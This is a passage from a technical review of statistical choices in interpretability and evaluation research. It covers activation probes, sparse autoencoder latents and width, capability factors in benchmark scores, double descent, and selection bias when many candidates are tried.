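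Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical analysts who choose probes by validation AUC. One chooses among the five standard probes, and the other can also choose a probe on autoencoder latents. At 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, they found no meaningful average gain in test AUC from the additional option. On the largest training sets, the second analyst picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average.

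At the smallest sample sizes, several probes often had a perfect validation score, and the tie-breaking rule favoured the latent probes. The small-sample result therefore mostly compares latent probes directly with standard ones. There was no average gain, which is evidence against the idea that latents reduce the number of labels needed. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

Much of the latent probes' apparent advantage also disappeared against a stronger baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all words in the prompt, latent probes beat standard probes that read only the last word on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When the standard probes could also read every word, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Gallifant and others (2025) found an advantage on safety-related datasets when using all latents, each reduced to on or off, though only against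 probes that read a single position.

Relying on a few latents can also make a probe fragile. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. An analyst with few labels might still use latents to look for an unexpected cue in her data, but they are unlikely to improve accuracy.

### Polynomial probes and small networks

A linear probe fails if a property holds at both extremes of a direction but not in the middle. If true sentences have values of −2 and 2 and false ones have 0, no single threshold separates them, but squaring the values gives 4, 4 and 0. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such powers to a linear probe. For an activation vector z, the score is

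w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ cₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to the degree of the polynomial and r from 1 to its rank. Each term projects the activations onto a learned direction uₖᵣ, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a weight cₖᵣ. With 4,096 dimensions and rank 64, each added degree needs 262,208 numbers, so a probe of degree 5 has 1,052,929. The rank limit still saves a lot, since an unrestricted polynomial of degree 2 would already have 8.4 million.

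Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, freeze it and then add higher-degree terms one degree at a time. A user can stop after any degree, and evaluate higher degrees only for prompts where the lower ones leave the classification uncertain. Oldfield and colleagues trained the probes to detect harmful prompts, using about 69,000 examples from WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to evade safety filters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts the probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

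| Model | Linear, test | Degree 5, test | Gain on test data | Gain on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

The gains are small for so many examples. For Qwen, almost none of the improvement on validation data carried over to the test set. For Llama, a simpler probe with only pairwise products scored 84.78, slightly more than the polynomial of degree 5. The higher degrees helped more on particular categories of harmful prompt, where they raised accuracy with some models by up to 10% over the linear probe.

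Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small training sets, but they expect both polynomial probes and networks to need stronger penalties on them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a ridge-penalised linear probe with networks that had one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units, and the linear probe outperformed the networks more often than not. With a few hundred labels, an analyst should try higher-order terms only if she has a specific reason to expect a nonlinear relationship.

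### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of probe. RAPTOR's accuracy was about 5 points higher at the best layer than its average across layers, and for class means the difference was 8 points.

Middle layers are a good place to start. Kantamneni and colleagues found that standard probes did best at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* also generally did best in the middle layers.

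An analyst with thousands of labels can search every layer, as Gao and colleagues did. With a few hundred, validation scores are so noisy that a layer may score highest by chance, and selecting the highest score overstates that layer's performance. It is better to compare a few layers chosen in advance, or to choose the layer on another dataset with a similar property.

### A worked choice for 300 examples

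Suppose an analyst has 300 independent sentences, half true and half false, and a 32-layer model with 4,096 activations per layer. She could proceed as follows:

1. She sets aside 60 sentences for testing, 30 of each kind, and uses the other 240 for every choice.
2. She picks layers 12, 16 and 20 in advance.
3. At each layer, she fits a ridge-penalised logistic probe with 30 penalties between λ = 50 and λ = 0.00005, using 10-fold cross-validation. She standardises the activations separately in each fold, on its 216 training sentences.
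4. She picks the layer and penalty with the lowest average log loss, which makes better use of few examples than accuracy because it also takes the probabilities into account.
5. If the winner is layer 16 with λ = 0.5, she standardises again on all 240 sentences and refits with λ = 0.5 × 216/240 = 0.45.
6. She runs the final probe once on the 60 test sentences.

If the probe gets 51 of the 60 right, its accuracy is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 92%. With an interval that wide, she can't detect the differences of 3 or 4 points between RAPTOR and the simpler linear methods. She therefore does better to choose a ridge probe in advance, based on comparisons across many datasets, than to choose between probe families using her own 300 sentences.

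If she also has 20,000 unlabelled sentences, a probe on the top 20 principal components is a sensible second candidate for step 3. If she wants a direction for steering, she can split the 240 sentences into two random halves, fit a probe to each and compute the cosine between the two directions. The halves share no sentences, so overlap can't inflate the cosine.

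## Choosing the number of capability factors in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few latent factors, interpreted as abilities, may account for most of the variation in scores. An analyst who knows how many factors to use can predict scores that nobody has measured. However, the number is hard to choose because there are few models, many of them are closely related, and most scores are missing.

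### Two factors from 2,604 scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 2,604 scores and filled 23.3% of the table. By the formula in the section on latent factors, a fit with r factors has r(217 − r) free parameters here:

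| Factors | Free parameters | Parameters per score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 430 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 642 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1,060 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 2,460 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 2,652 | 1.02 |

With 13 or more factors, the model has more parameters than there are scores. If the analyst holds out a third of the scores for testing, this happens with 9 or more. The ratio of parameters to scores is higher for some benchmarks than for the whole table. The average benchmark has about 20 scores, but for a benchmark with only 8, a two-factor fit estimates two loadings, a mean and a standard deviation, or 0.5 parameters per score.

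To choose the number of factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute. This method fills the gaps with provisional values, computes the closest rank-r table, replaces the provisional values with those from that table, and repeats until the values settle. The median percentage error on the hidden scores was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, both for raw scores and for scores on the logit scale, ln(s/(100 − s)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100.

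The final predictor, BenchPress, instead standardises the logit scores of each benchmark, then predicts each score as the model's average plus a rank-2 correction with a ridge penalty. Its median error on hidden scores is 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average.

The model's average is a factor that affects every benchmark equally, so each fit describes a model by up to three numbers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the rank of 2 from the Soft-Impute results and didn't tune it again for BenchPress. For two other methods, they tuned the number of factors, trying 1, 2, 3 and 5. This usually selected one factor for a factorisation restricted to non-negative numbers, and three or five for probabilistic matrix factorisation. Both methods predicted worse than BenchPress, but the results show that the best number of factors depends partly on the fitting method.

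The scores are also noisy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning the same prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that switching evaluation software can change it by more than 5. An ability that affects scores by only a few points would therefore be hard to detect in this table.

### When two benchmarks share only a few models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried predicting one benchmark from others by regression. Often only 5 to 12 models have scores on both benchmarks in a pair. A joint regression on seven other benchmarks has eight parameters, counting the intercept, so with eight models it would fit the data exactly.

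They instead fitted a separate regression for each of the most closely related benchmarks, skipped pairs with fewer than five shared models, and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to regressions that fitted better. With 12 models and independent Gaussian predictors, estimating the slope and intercept of one such regression multiplies the noise part of the expected squared error by 1.2, while estimating seven slopes and an intercept together multiplies it by 3.6. A single predictor omits any extra information in the other six, but this adds little error when benchmarks are as closely related as these.

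The averaged regressions were about as accurate as BenchPress, with a median error of 4.64 points in one of the best versions. That version could predict only 84% of the hidden scores, because the others had no usable related benchmark.

Benchmarks also look more closely related than they are when they share few models. Of 132 benchmarks, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with another benchmark. But with five shared models, two unrelated benchmarks reach that level about 7% of the time. With 50 independent, unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one reaches it is 97%. As a warning, Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a correlation of 0.99 across five models between a benchmark of economically valuable work and one of web search. They attribute it to the sample, since all five were frontier models that differed mainly in overall strength.

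### The check on newer models

The 84 models come from only 13 providers, and 20 are from OpenAI, so a low error may be due to near-copies in the training data instead of general factors.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models and repeated the comparison of ranks. For each removed model separately, they used the older models and two-thirds of its own scores to predict the rest. Rank 2 was still best on the logit scale. On the raw scale, the errors at ranks 1, 2 and 3 were nearly the same, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The check supports a small number of factors but is weaker evidence for exactly two.

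Older relatives of the 17 models stayed in the training data. A separate test removed every model from the same provider as the one being predicted. The resulting increase in error wasn't significant at the 1% level that Zeng and Papailiopoulos had set, though the increase in percentage error came close (p = 0.011).

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on simulated new releases. For each of 27 models, they fitted it only to models released earlier, then revealed some of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These medians count each revealed score as an error of zero. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are zero, so the median over all 30 is only the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores. Part of the improvement from five to ten therefore comes from the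 scoring method.

In August 2026 Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated the table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, where BenchPress had a median error of 4.43 points. They kept BenchPress's rank at 2, so the update supports the predictor but doesn't retest the number of factors. They also warn that a third factor may appear as the table grows.

### How much two components must explain

The second line of evidence comes from four sub-tables with no missing scores. In each, two principal components explained more than 90% of the variance. An analyst can't judge these percentages without knowing how much variance two components would explain even if the scores did not reflect two underlying factors.

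With two models, one component explains 100% of the variance, because any two points lie on a line. Six models have at most five components once each benchmark's average is subtracted, however many benchmarks there are. The shares of these five components add up to 100%, so the largest two must explain at least 40% of the variance, even if the scores are pure noise. In general, the largest two must explain at least 2/k of the variance, where k is the number of benchmarks or one less than the number of models, whichever is smaller.

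| Benchmarks | Models | Possible components | Floor for two | Reported for one | Reported for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 50% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 29% | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 33% | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 5 | 40% | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The top two components of pure noise would explain more of the variance than the floor, because noise spreads unevenly over the components. In tables of these shapes, they would explain roughly 60 to 70% if every column has the same variance. The reported 95.9% is therefore well above noise, but much less impressive than it would be in a large table.

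Most of the 95.9% also comes from the first component, which alone explains 89.6%. The second adds 6 to 13 percentage points in the four sub-tables. In the sub-table with 42 models, one component explains more than 90%, so a 90% rule would choose one factor there. The sub-tables are good evidence for a dominant general factor but provide little evidence about whether there is exactly one more.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe centring the columns of the sub-tables but don't mention standardising them. If they left the scores unscaled, a benchmark with a standard deviation of 30 points would contribute nine times as much variance as one with a standard deviation of 10, and the second component could reflect one or two benchmarks with widely spread scores.

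### Why published counts differ

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. They found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two later analyses of scores from a public leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ruan and others (2024) kept three principal components because that number worked best for predicting other tasks.

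Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a borderline second one that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that a single component became more dominant when they fine-tuned every model on the same training data before each test.

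| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Basis for the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures specified in advance | One dominant factor and one narrower |
| Ruan and others | 77 | 7 | Prediction of other tasks | Three components |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | From an index of 39 | Parallel analysis | One component and a borderline second |
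| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | Share of variance | One component with 70%, or 86% after fine-tuning |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Error on hidden scores | Two factors |

Some of these results agree more than they appear to. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, the average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56. The largest eigenvalue of a correlation table for p tasks is at least 1 + (p − 1) times the average correlation, which here is 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6. This is 58% of the total variance of 27, and far above the noise edge of about 3.9 for a table of this size. Their data therefore also contain a dominant general component. Burnell and colleagues then rotated the factors, which means mixing them so that each task depends mainly on one. Rotation spread the shared variance over three correlated factors, which account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. These rotated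 shares aren't eigenvalues, so we can't use them to tell whether the second and third factors also exceed the noise edge.

Three factors are a lot to estimate from 29 models. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their factor model fits poorly. It scores 0.70 on a fit index for which Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. A Bayesian analysis also found three factors with similar loadings, but it used the same 29 models.

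A few of those models also have a large influence on the factors. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci account for 78% of the sum of squared published scores on the reasoning factor, and the small InstructGPT ada model alone accounts for 56% of the sum on the language-modelling factor. A sample without these three models might well give different factors.

A factor is visible only if several tests depend on it, so the choice of tests matters. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, and these tests define their language-modelling factor. Leaderboards of question-answering benchmarks have no such tests, so they can't reveal this factor even if it exists.

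The first factor will also be more dominant in a sample that runs from tiny models to the strongest ones than in a sample of models of similar strength. Suppose that overall ability varies with a standard deviation of 20 points across the wide sample, and that each benchmark adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. Two benchmarks then have a correlation of 400/425 = 0.94. Among models of similar strength, the standard deviation of overall ability might be only 5 points, which lowers the correlation to 25/50 = 0.5.

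Kearns argues that this factor often measures little more than model size. The earlier analyses suggest that size explains only part of it. Size accounted for 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and its correlations with the three factors of Burnell and colleagues were 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51. Kearns proposes a model in which size predicts abilities and abilities predict scores, allowing for measurement error. In that model the dominant factor disappears, so the number of factors also depends on whether an analyst treats size as a background variable.

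Filling gaps in the table can also change the number of factors found. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. These averages contain less noise than measured scores and follow patterns already in the table, so they can exaggerate its factors. Parallel analysis, which compares the table with random data, can miss weaker factors when the first is as strong as it is here, where the first component explains about half of the variance. Epoch AI's borderline second component could therefore be an artefact of the filled gaps or a clear factor that parallel analysis understates.

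Zhang and colleagues call the score matrix essentially rank one after fine-tuning, but this describes the size of the first component rather than the number of real ones. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. If the columns are standardised, 7% of the variance across 24 benchmarks is an eigenvalue of 1.7. The 23 eigenvalues after the first average only 0.15, and the largest eigenvalue from independent noise with that average would be about 0.4, so the second component is small but still larger than noise would explain.

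The analyses also had different aims. Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted the best predictions. The best rank for prediction can be lower than the true rank, so their rank of 2 is compatible with three or more real abilities. Burnell and colleagues wanted an interpretable description, so they had reason to keep a factor that might add little to predictive accuracy.

### What a second factor means

Even when the number of factors is fixed, the data don't determine what the factors are. Suppose a model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding. We can describe it as having a mathematical ability of 80 and a coding ability of 60, or a general ability of 70 and a lean towards mathematics of 10. Both descriptions use two numbers and reproduce the scores exactly, so goodness of fit can't distinguish them.

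In the analysis by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, all 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign, and it ranks models much as their average scores do. The second factor has long-context and coding tests at one end, and competition mathematics and web-search tasks at the other. Four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models. Epoch AI's analysis agrees with this one more on which models stand out than on which skill distinguishes them. Its second component also has Claude models at one end and mathematics at the other, but the Claude end goes with agentic tasks such as operating a computer.

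Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. That is plausible, but other differences between providers could produce the same pattern. Providers report many of the scores in public tables themselves, and they may use different prompts, reasoning budgets or software. If a provider tested its models under more favourable conditions on some benchmarks, that could create a factor without any difference in ability.

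Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed a possible cause and measured the result. Before fine-tuning, models differed in how much training they had on each kind of task. After all of them were fine-tuned on the same examples, the share of variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%. Among the Qwen models, which come from a single provider, it fell from 26% to 7%. They infer that the extra components may partly reflect exposure to particular tasks.

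Their experiment doesn't separate familiarity with a test from skill gained through practice. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems can teach both the answer format and some mathematics. The extra factors still matter to a user who plans to run a model without fine-tuning, because that user needs to know what the model can do now. The largest models in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

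The general factor can also be interpreted in two ways. Epoch AI describes a "deep" possibility, in which one underlying ability drives success on many tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at the same time. Suppose that successive models score 20, 50 and 80 on both mathematics and coding. The scores correlate perfectly whether one ability drives both or the developer trained each skill separately. Factor analysis of the scores therefore can't distinguish the two possibilities, but researchers could test them by training a model on one skill and measuring whether the other improves.

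An analyst can test an interpretation of the second factor in a similar way. If she thinks it represents coding ability, she should run new coding tests on models from several providers, using the same software and settings for all. The factor should predict those scores better than overall ability does, even among models from the same provider. If it only predicts which company made a model, it may still help fill gaps in the table, but she shouldn't call it coding ability.

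## Choosing the size of a small network or a sparse autoencoder

A least-squares model can first fit its training data exactly at p = n. For a neural network, the parameter count alone doesn't determine this threshold, because the amount of data a network can fit also depends on how long it trains and how noisy the labels are. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues therefore define a network's effective model complexity as the largest number of samples that its training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to n.

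"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) describes image classifiers of increasing width trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 15% of the training labels wrong. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit the training set, and then fell again. This double descent also appeared over the course of training in large networks of a fixed size. More training data also made some translation networks worse. They predicted less well after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because they were near the size at which a network can just fit the larger set.

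The peak was highest with noisy labels. With correct labels, the error on CIFAR-10 only levelled off near the threshold, but the harder CIFAR-100 still produced a peak. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, because the network never fits its data exactly. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The risk is greater for small networks that researchers train to completion on limited data in order to study them.

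### A toy network that memorises

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked inside such a network. Each of its inputs has 10,000 features. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about ten are active at a time. After rescaling every input to length 1, they trained the network to compress it to two numbers and reconstruct it:

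h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. W holds two weights for each feature, and b holds one bias.

With many training examples, the network gives five features their own directions in the two-dimensional space, arranged as a regular pentagon, and mostly leaves out the other 9,995. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Superposition works because sparse features are rarely active together.

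With few examples, the network instead spaces the training examples evenly around a circle. Two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so nearly every active feature belongs to a single example. When the network decodes a point on the circle, Wᵀ produces a mixture of the training examples, weighted by how closely their points align with it. The biases cancel the contributions of the two neighbours and ReLU removes what is left of the others, leaving only the right example. To reconstruct T examples exactly, the circle needs a squared radius of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which is 1.4 for 5 examples and about 500 for 100. Memorising more examples therefore takes larger weights.

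In between, the test loss has a bump. In the original experiment, the loss there rose to only about 1.01, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. A replication by Adam Jermyn, published with the paper, had losses of up to 5,000 in the same range, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn also reports double descent with fewer and less sparse features and with other loss functions.

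Jermyn then asked what determines when the network switches to representing features. Changing the penalty on the weights made no difference. Across networks with very different sparsity, the switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, though this pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions.

Ten appearances of each feature aren't a safe minimum, however. In Anthropic's informal report *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Jermyn and two of the original researchers traced the confusing middle range to poor optimisation. With better-tuned training, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature had appeared about 500 times. Above roughly 1,000 examples, the network stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones.

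An interpretation of a network near the threshold may therefore describe its training examples. A researcher who trains this network on 500 inputs and finds a tidy polygon might think each corner represents a concept, when it represents a single input. She can check by training a second network on fresh inputs from the same source, since real features should reappear and memorised examples won't. She should also count how often the rarest feature she wants to interpret appears in her data. Larger networks may store both features and memorised examples. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains double descent as a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise.

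### The width of a sparse autoencoder

For an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the common TopK design, it keeps only the k largest. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the latent adds when it fires. The width is the number of latents.

An autoencoder with 65,536 latents for 4,096-dimensional activations has 2 × 65,536 × 4,096 weights, or about 540 million. A billion tokens (words or parts of words) supply about 4 trillion activation values, more than 7,000 per weight. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but even if each 1,000-token document counted as one sample, there would be a million samples. The decoder predicts each activation value from 65,536 latents, so p/n would be only about 0.07.

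The ratio is very different for a single rare latent. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens fires about 100 times in a billion tokens, and its direction has 4,096 coordinates, so there are about 41 coordinates per example.

A latent that fires only 100 times can still have a reasonably accurate decoder direction, because each firing supplies a value for every coordinate and the direction is roughly an average over the 100 activations. Suppose the unexplained part of an activation has eight times the squared length of the latent's own contribution, as it would if 64 equally strong latents together explained 89% of the variance. Two such averages from separate texts would then have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 8/100) = 0.93. With ten firings each, it would be 0.56. The encoder is harder to fit, because training has to determine when the latent should fire from the same 100 cases,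 much like fitting a probe with 4,096 weights and 100 positive examples.

### Do rare latents reappear?

Researchers usually test latents by training the same autoencoder again from different random starting weights. They count a latent as shared if the other run has one pointing in a similar direction, typically with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders with 32,768 latents shared only 42% of them after training on 8 billion tokens. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a larger language model, shared 30%. On the smaller model, the overlap fell as width increased and rose with longer training. Across nine runs, the latents that fired least often were those found in only one run. But many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones, so rarity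 can't fully explain the lack of overlap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 activations. Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. A latent that fires on 0.18% of a billion tokens has 1.8 million examples, so too little data can't explain its instability. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

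Gerasimov and colleagues propose a different cause for latents that change between runs. If several features lie in one plane, two runs can learn different directions within it and reconstruct the activations about equally well. They found that the unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace. In synthetic data with 20 features confined to a plane, the latents for those features reappeared in other runs about 25% of the time, while those for the other 80 features nearly always reappeared.

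Firing frequency is also a weak predictor of stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report an AUROC of 0.61 for frequency alone on a small Pythia model and 0.49 on GPT-2 small. On the Pythia model, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours predicted stability much better (AUROC 0.82), and latents in crowded regions were more stable. However, Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once in 13,000, and the latent in the example above is hundreds of times rarer than that. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritise consistent features, covers very rare features, but in synthetic data. There, rarer features were less similar between runs, and autoencoders learned the rarest inconsistently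 or not at all.

All three studies of language models used the same text in the same order for every run, so two runs can agree on a direction that the same 100 examples have distorted in both. Changing the starting weights tests whether the solution is unique, but an analyst worried about having too few examples should also change the text.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. For one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction of new text is not evidence that the individual latents would stay much the same with more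 training data.

### Splitting and absorption

A wider autoencoder can reconstruct held-out activations better while its latents become less useful. Because the held-out error falls, this isn't overfitting. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and the latents that achieve this may not be the ones a researcher wants.

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a wide autoencoder replace one general latent in a smaller one. Some splits are informative, but others produce dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should fire. Suppose one latent fires on words that start with L and another on the word "lion". If the "lion" latent's direction also encodes that the word starts with L, the autoencoder can reconstruct "lion" with one active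 latent instead of two. The L latent then doesn't fire on "lion", so anyone using it to detect words that start with L will miss that word.

More data doesn't solve this. Ghosh and colleagues evaluated autoencoders with SAEBench, a suite that tests reconstruction, absorption and several uses of latents. Autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference, which was trained on 500 million tokens. Absorption doesn't seem to be worst for rare features either. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty against splitting and absorption, and examines 26 features that represent letters. Absorption rose slightly with a feature's frequency (rank correlation 0.40, p = 0.041), and was below 0.1 for Q, J and X. But even these letters are common compared with a latent that fires once in ten million tokens.

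The width of a sparse autoencoder seems to affect absorption, which increases with the number of latents according to Paulo and Belrose. However, they found no absorption in their own autoencoders, possibly because the existing measure of absorption was designed for a different part of the network.

### Choosing the width by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the width that takes the fewest bits to describe the activations at a fixed reconstruction error. If k latents are active on average, the width is F and each active value takes B bits, then

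bits per token ≈ k × (B + log₂ F)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. An open autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active latents, 25,000 in total and B = 7 needs about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so it is worthwhile only if the autoencoder then reaches the same error with about 62 active latents instead of 65.

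At the other extreme, an autoencoder could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006: 7 for the value and 1,999 to identify the latent. This is still more than 1,405 bits, so their argument against extreme width holds.

The criterion can also reject some splits. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. The autoencoder can use one latent for each, or split them into three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The reconstruction is the same either way. Using the exact cost of each latent's on-off pattern:

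| Tokens with both A and B | Latents | Average number active | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | Three | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | Three | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Counting active latents always favours splitting off a separate latent for "both A and B", but description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on handwritten digits. Latents in the widest and sparsest autoencoders resembled whole digits from the dataset, while those in the narrowest resembled small fragments. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The result is encouraging, but strokes are easy to recognise, and nobody knows what the right latents for a language model look like.

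The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. Spread over a billion tokens, these add only about 2 bits per token for the autoencoder with 65,536 latents, but they matter for rare latents. At 7 bits per coordinate, one latent's direction takes 28,672 bits. If the latent replaces three others whenever it fires, it saves about 46 bits each time, so it has to fire over 600 times to save more bits than its direction takes.

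A short description may not be interpretable, and the criterion may favour a different design. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the criterion to a vision model and finds that latents grouped into small blocks give shorter descriptions than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every width tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions did best. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that some subspaces are reproducible even when the individual directions in them are not.

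An analyst who only needs accurate reconstruction can choose the width by held-out error alone. If she wants to interpret individual latents, she can use description length to narrow down the widths. She can then train each remaining candidate twice on different text and interpret only the latents that appear in both runs. She can also build an autoencoder from latents that recur across many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and, after brief further training, matched the original's reconstruction. Automatic explanations of the latents became slightly more accurate (0.85 versus 0.82), but scores on two tests of targeted interventions fell slightly.

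## Reporting performance after many candidates have been tried

To choose a layer, a penalty or a width, an analyst scores many candidates and keeps the best. That candidate's score is usually higher than its true performance, because it was chosen partly by luck. This selection bias can make a probe look useful even when the activations contain no information about the label.

### The best of 160 probes

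Suppose an analyst trains a probe at each of 32 layers with each of 5 penalties and scores all 160 on the same 100 test sentences. If the activations contain no information about the label, every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. An accuracy measured on 100 sentences has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 160 independent scores averages 2.67 standard errors above the mean, or about 63%. The best of 10 would average 58%, and the best of 2,800 about 67%.

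The scores of real candidates are correlated because the candidates share test sentences and similar penalties lead to similar predictions. Luck that all candidates share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the excess over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − r), so the best of 160 averages about 59% at r = 0.5 and 56% at r = 0.8. A larger test set also reduces the excess, and with 1,000 sentences the best of 160 independent scores averages 54%.

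Selection can also lead to a worse model. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples and tuned a nonlinear version of ridge regression on each by 4-fold cross-validation. The average cross-validation error kept falling throughout tuning, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because later adjustments fitted peculiarities of the sample.

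Tuning more settings makes this more likely. In another comparison, Cawley and Talbot gave a classifier either one scale for all inputs or a separate scale for each, and chose the scales by marginal likelihood. Separate scales improved the marginal likelihood on all 13 benchmark datasets but raised the test error on nine of them. On one dataset with 20 inputs, the error rose from 4.4% to 8.6%.

### Nested cross-validation

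Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop to choose a candidate and an outer loop to score the choice:

1. Split the independent samples into, say, five outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Run the whole search on the other four, scoring every candidate by cross-validation within them, and pick the winner.
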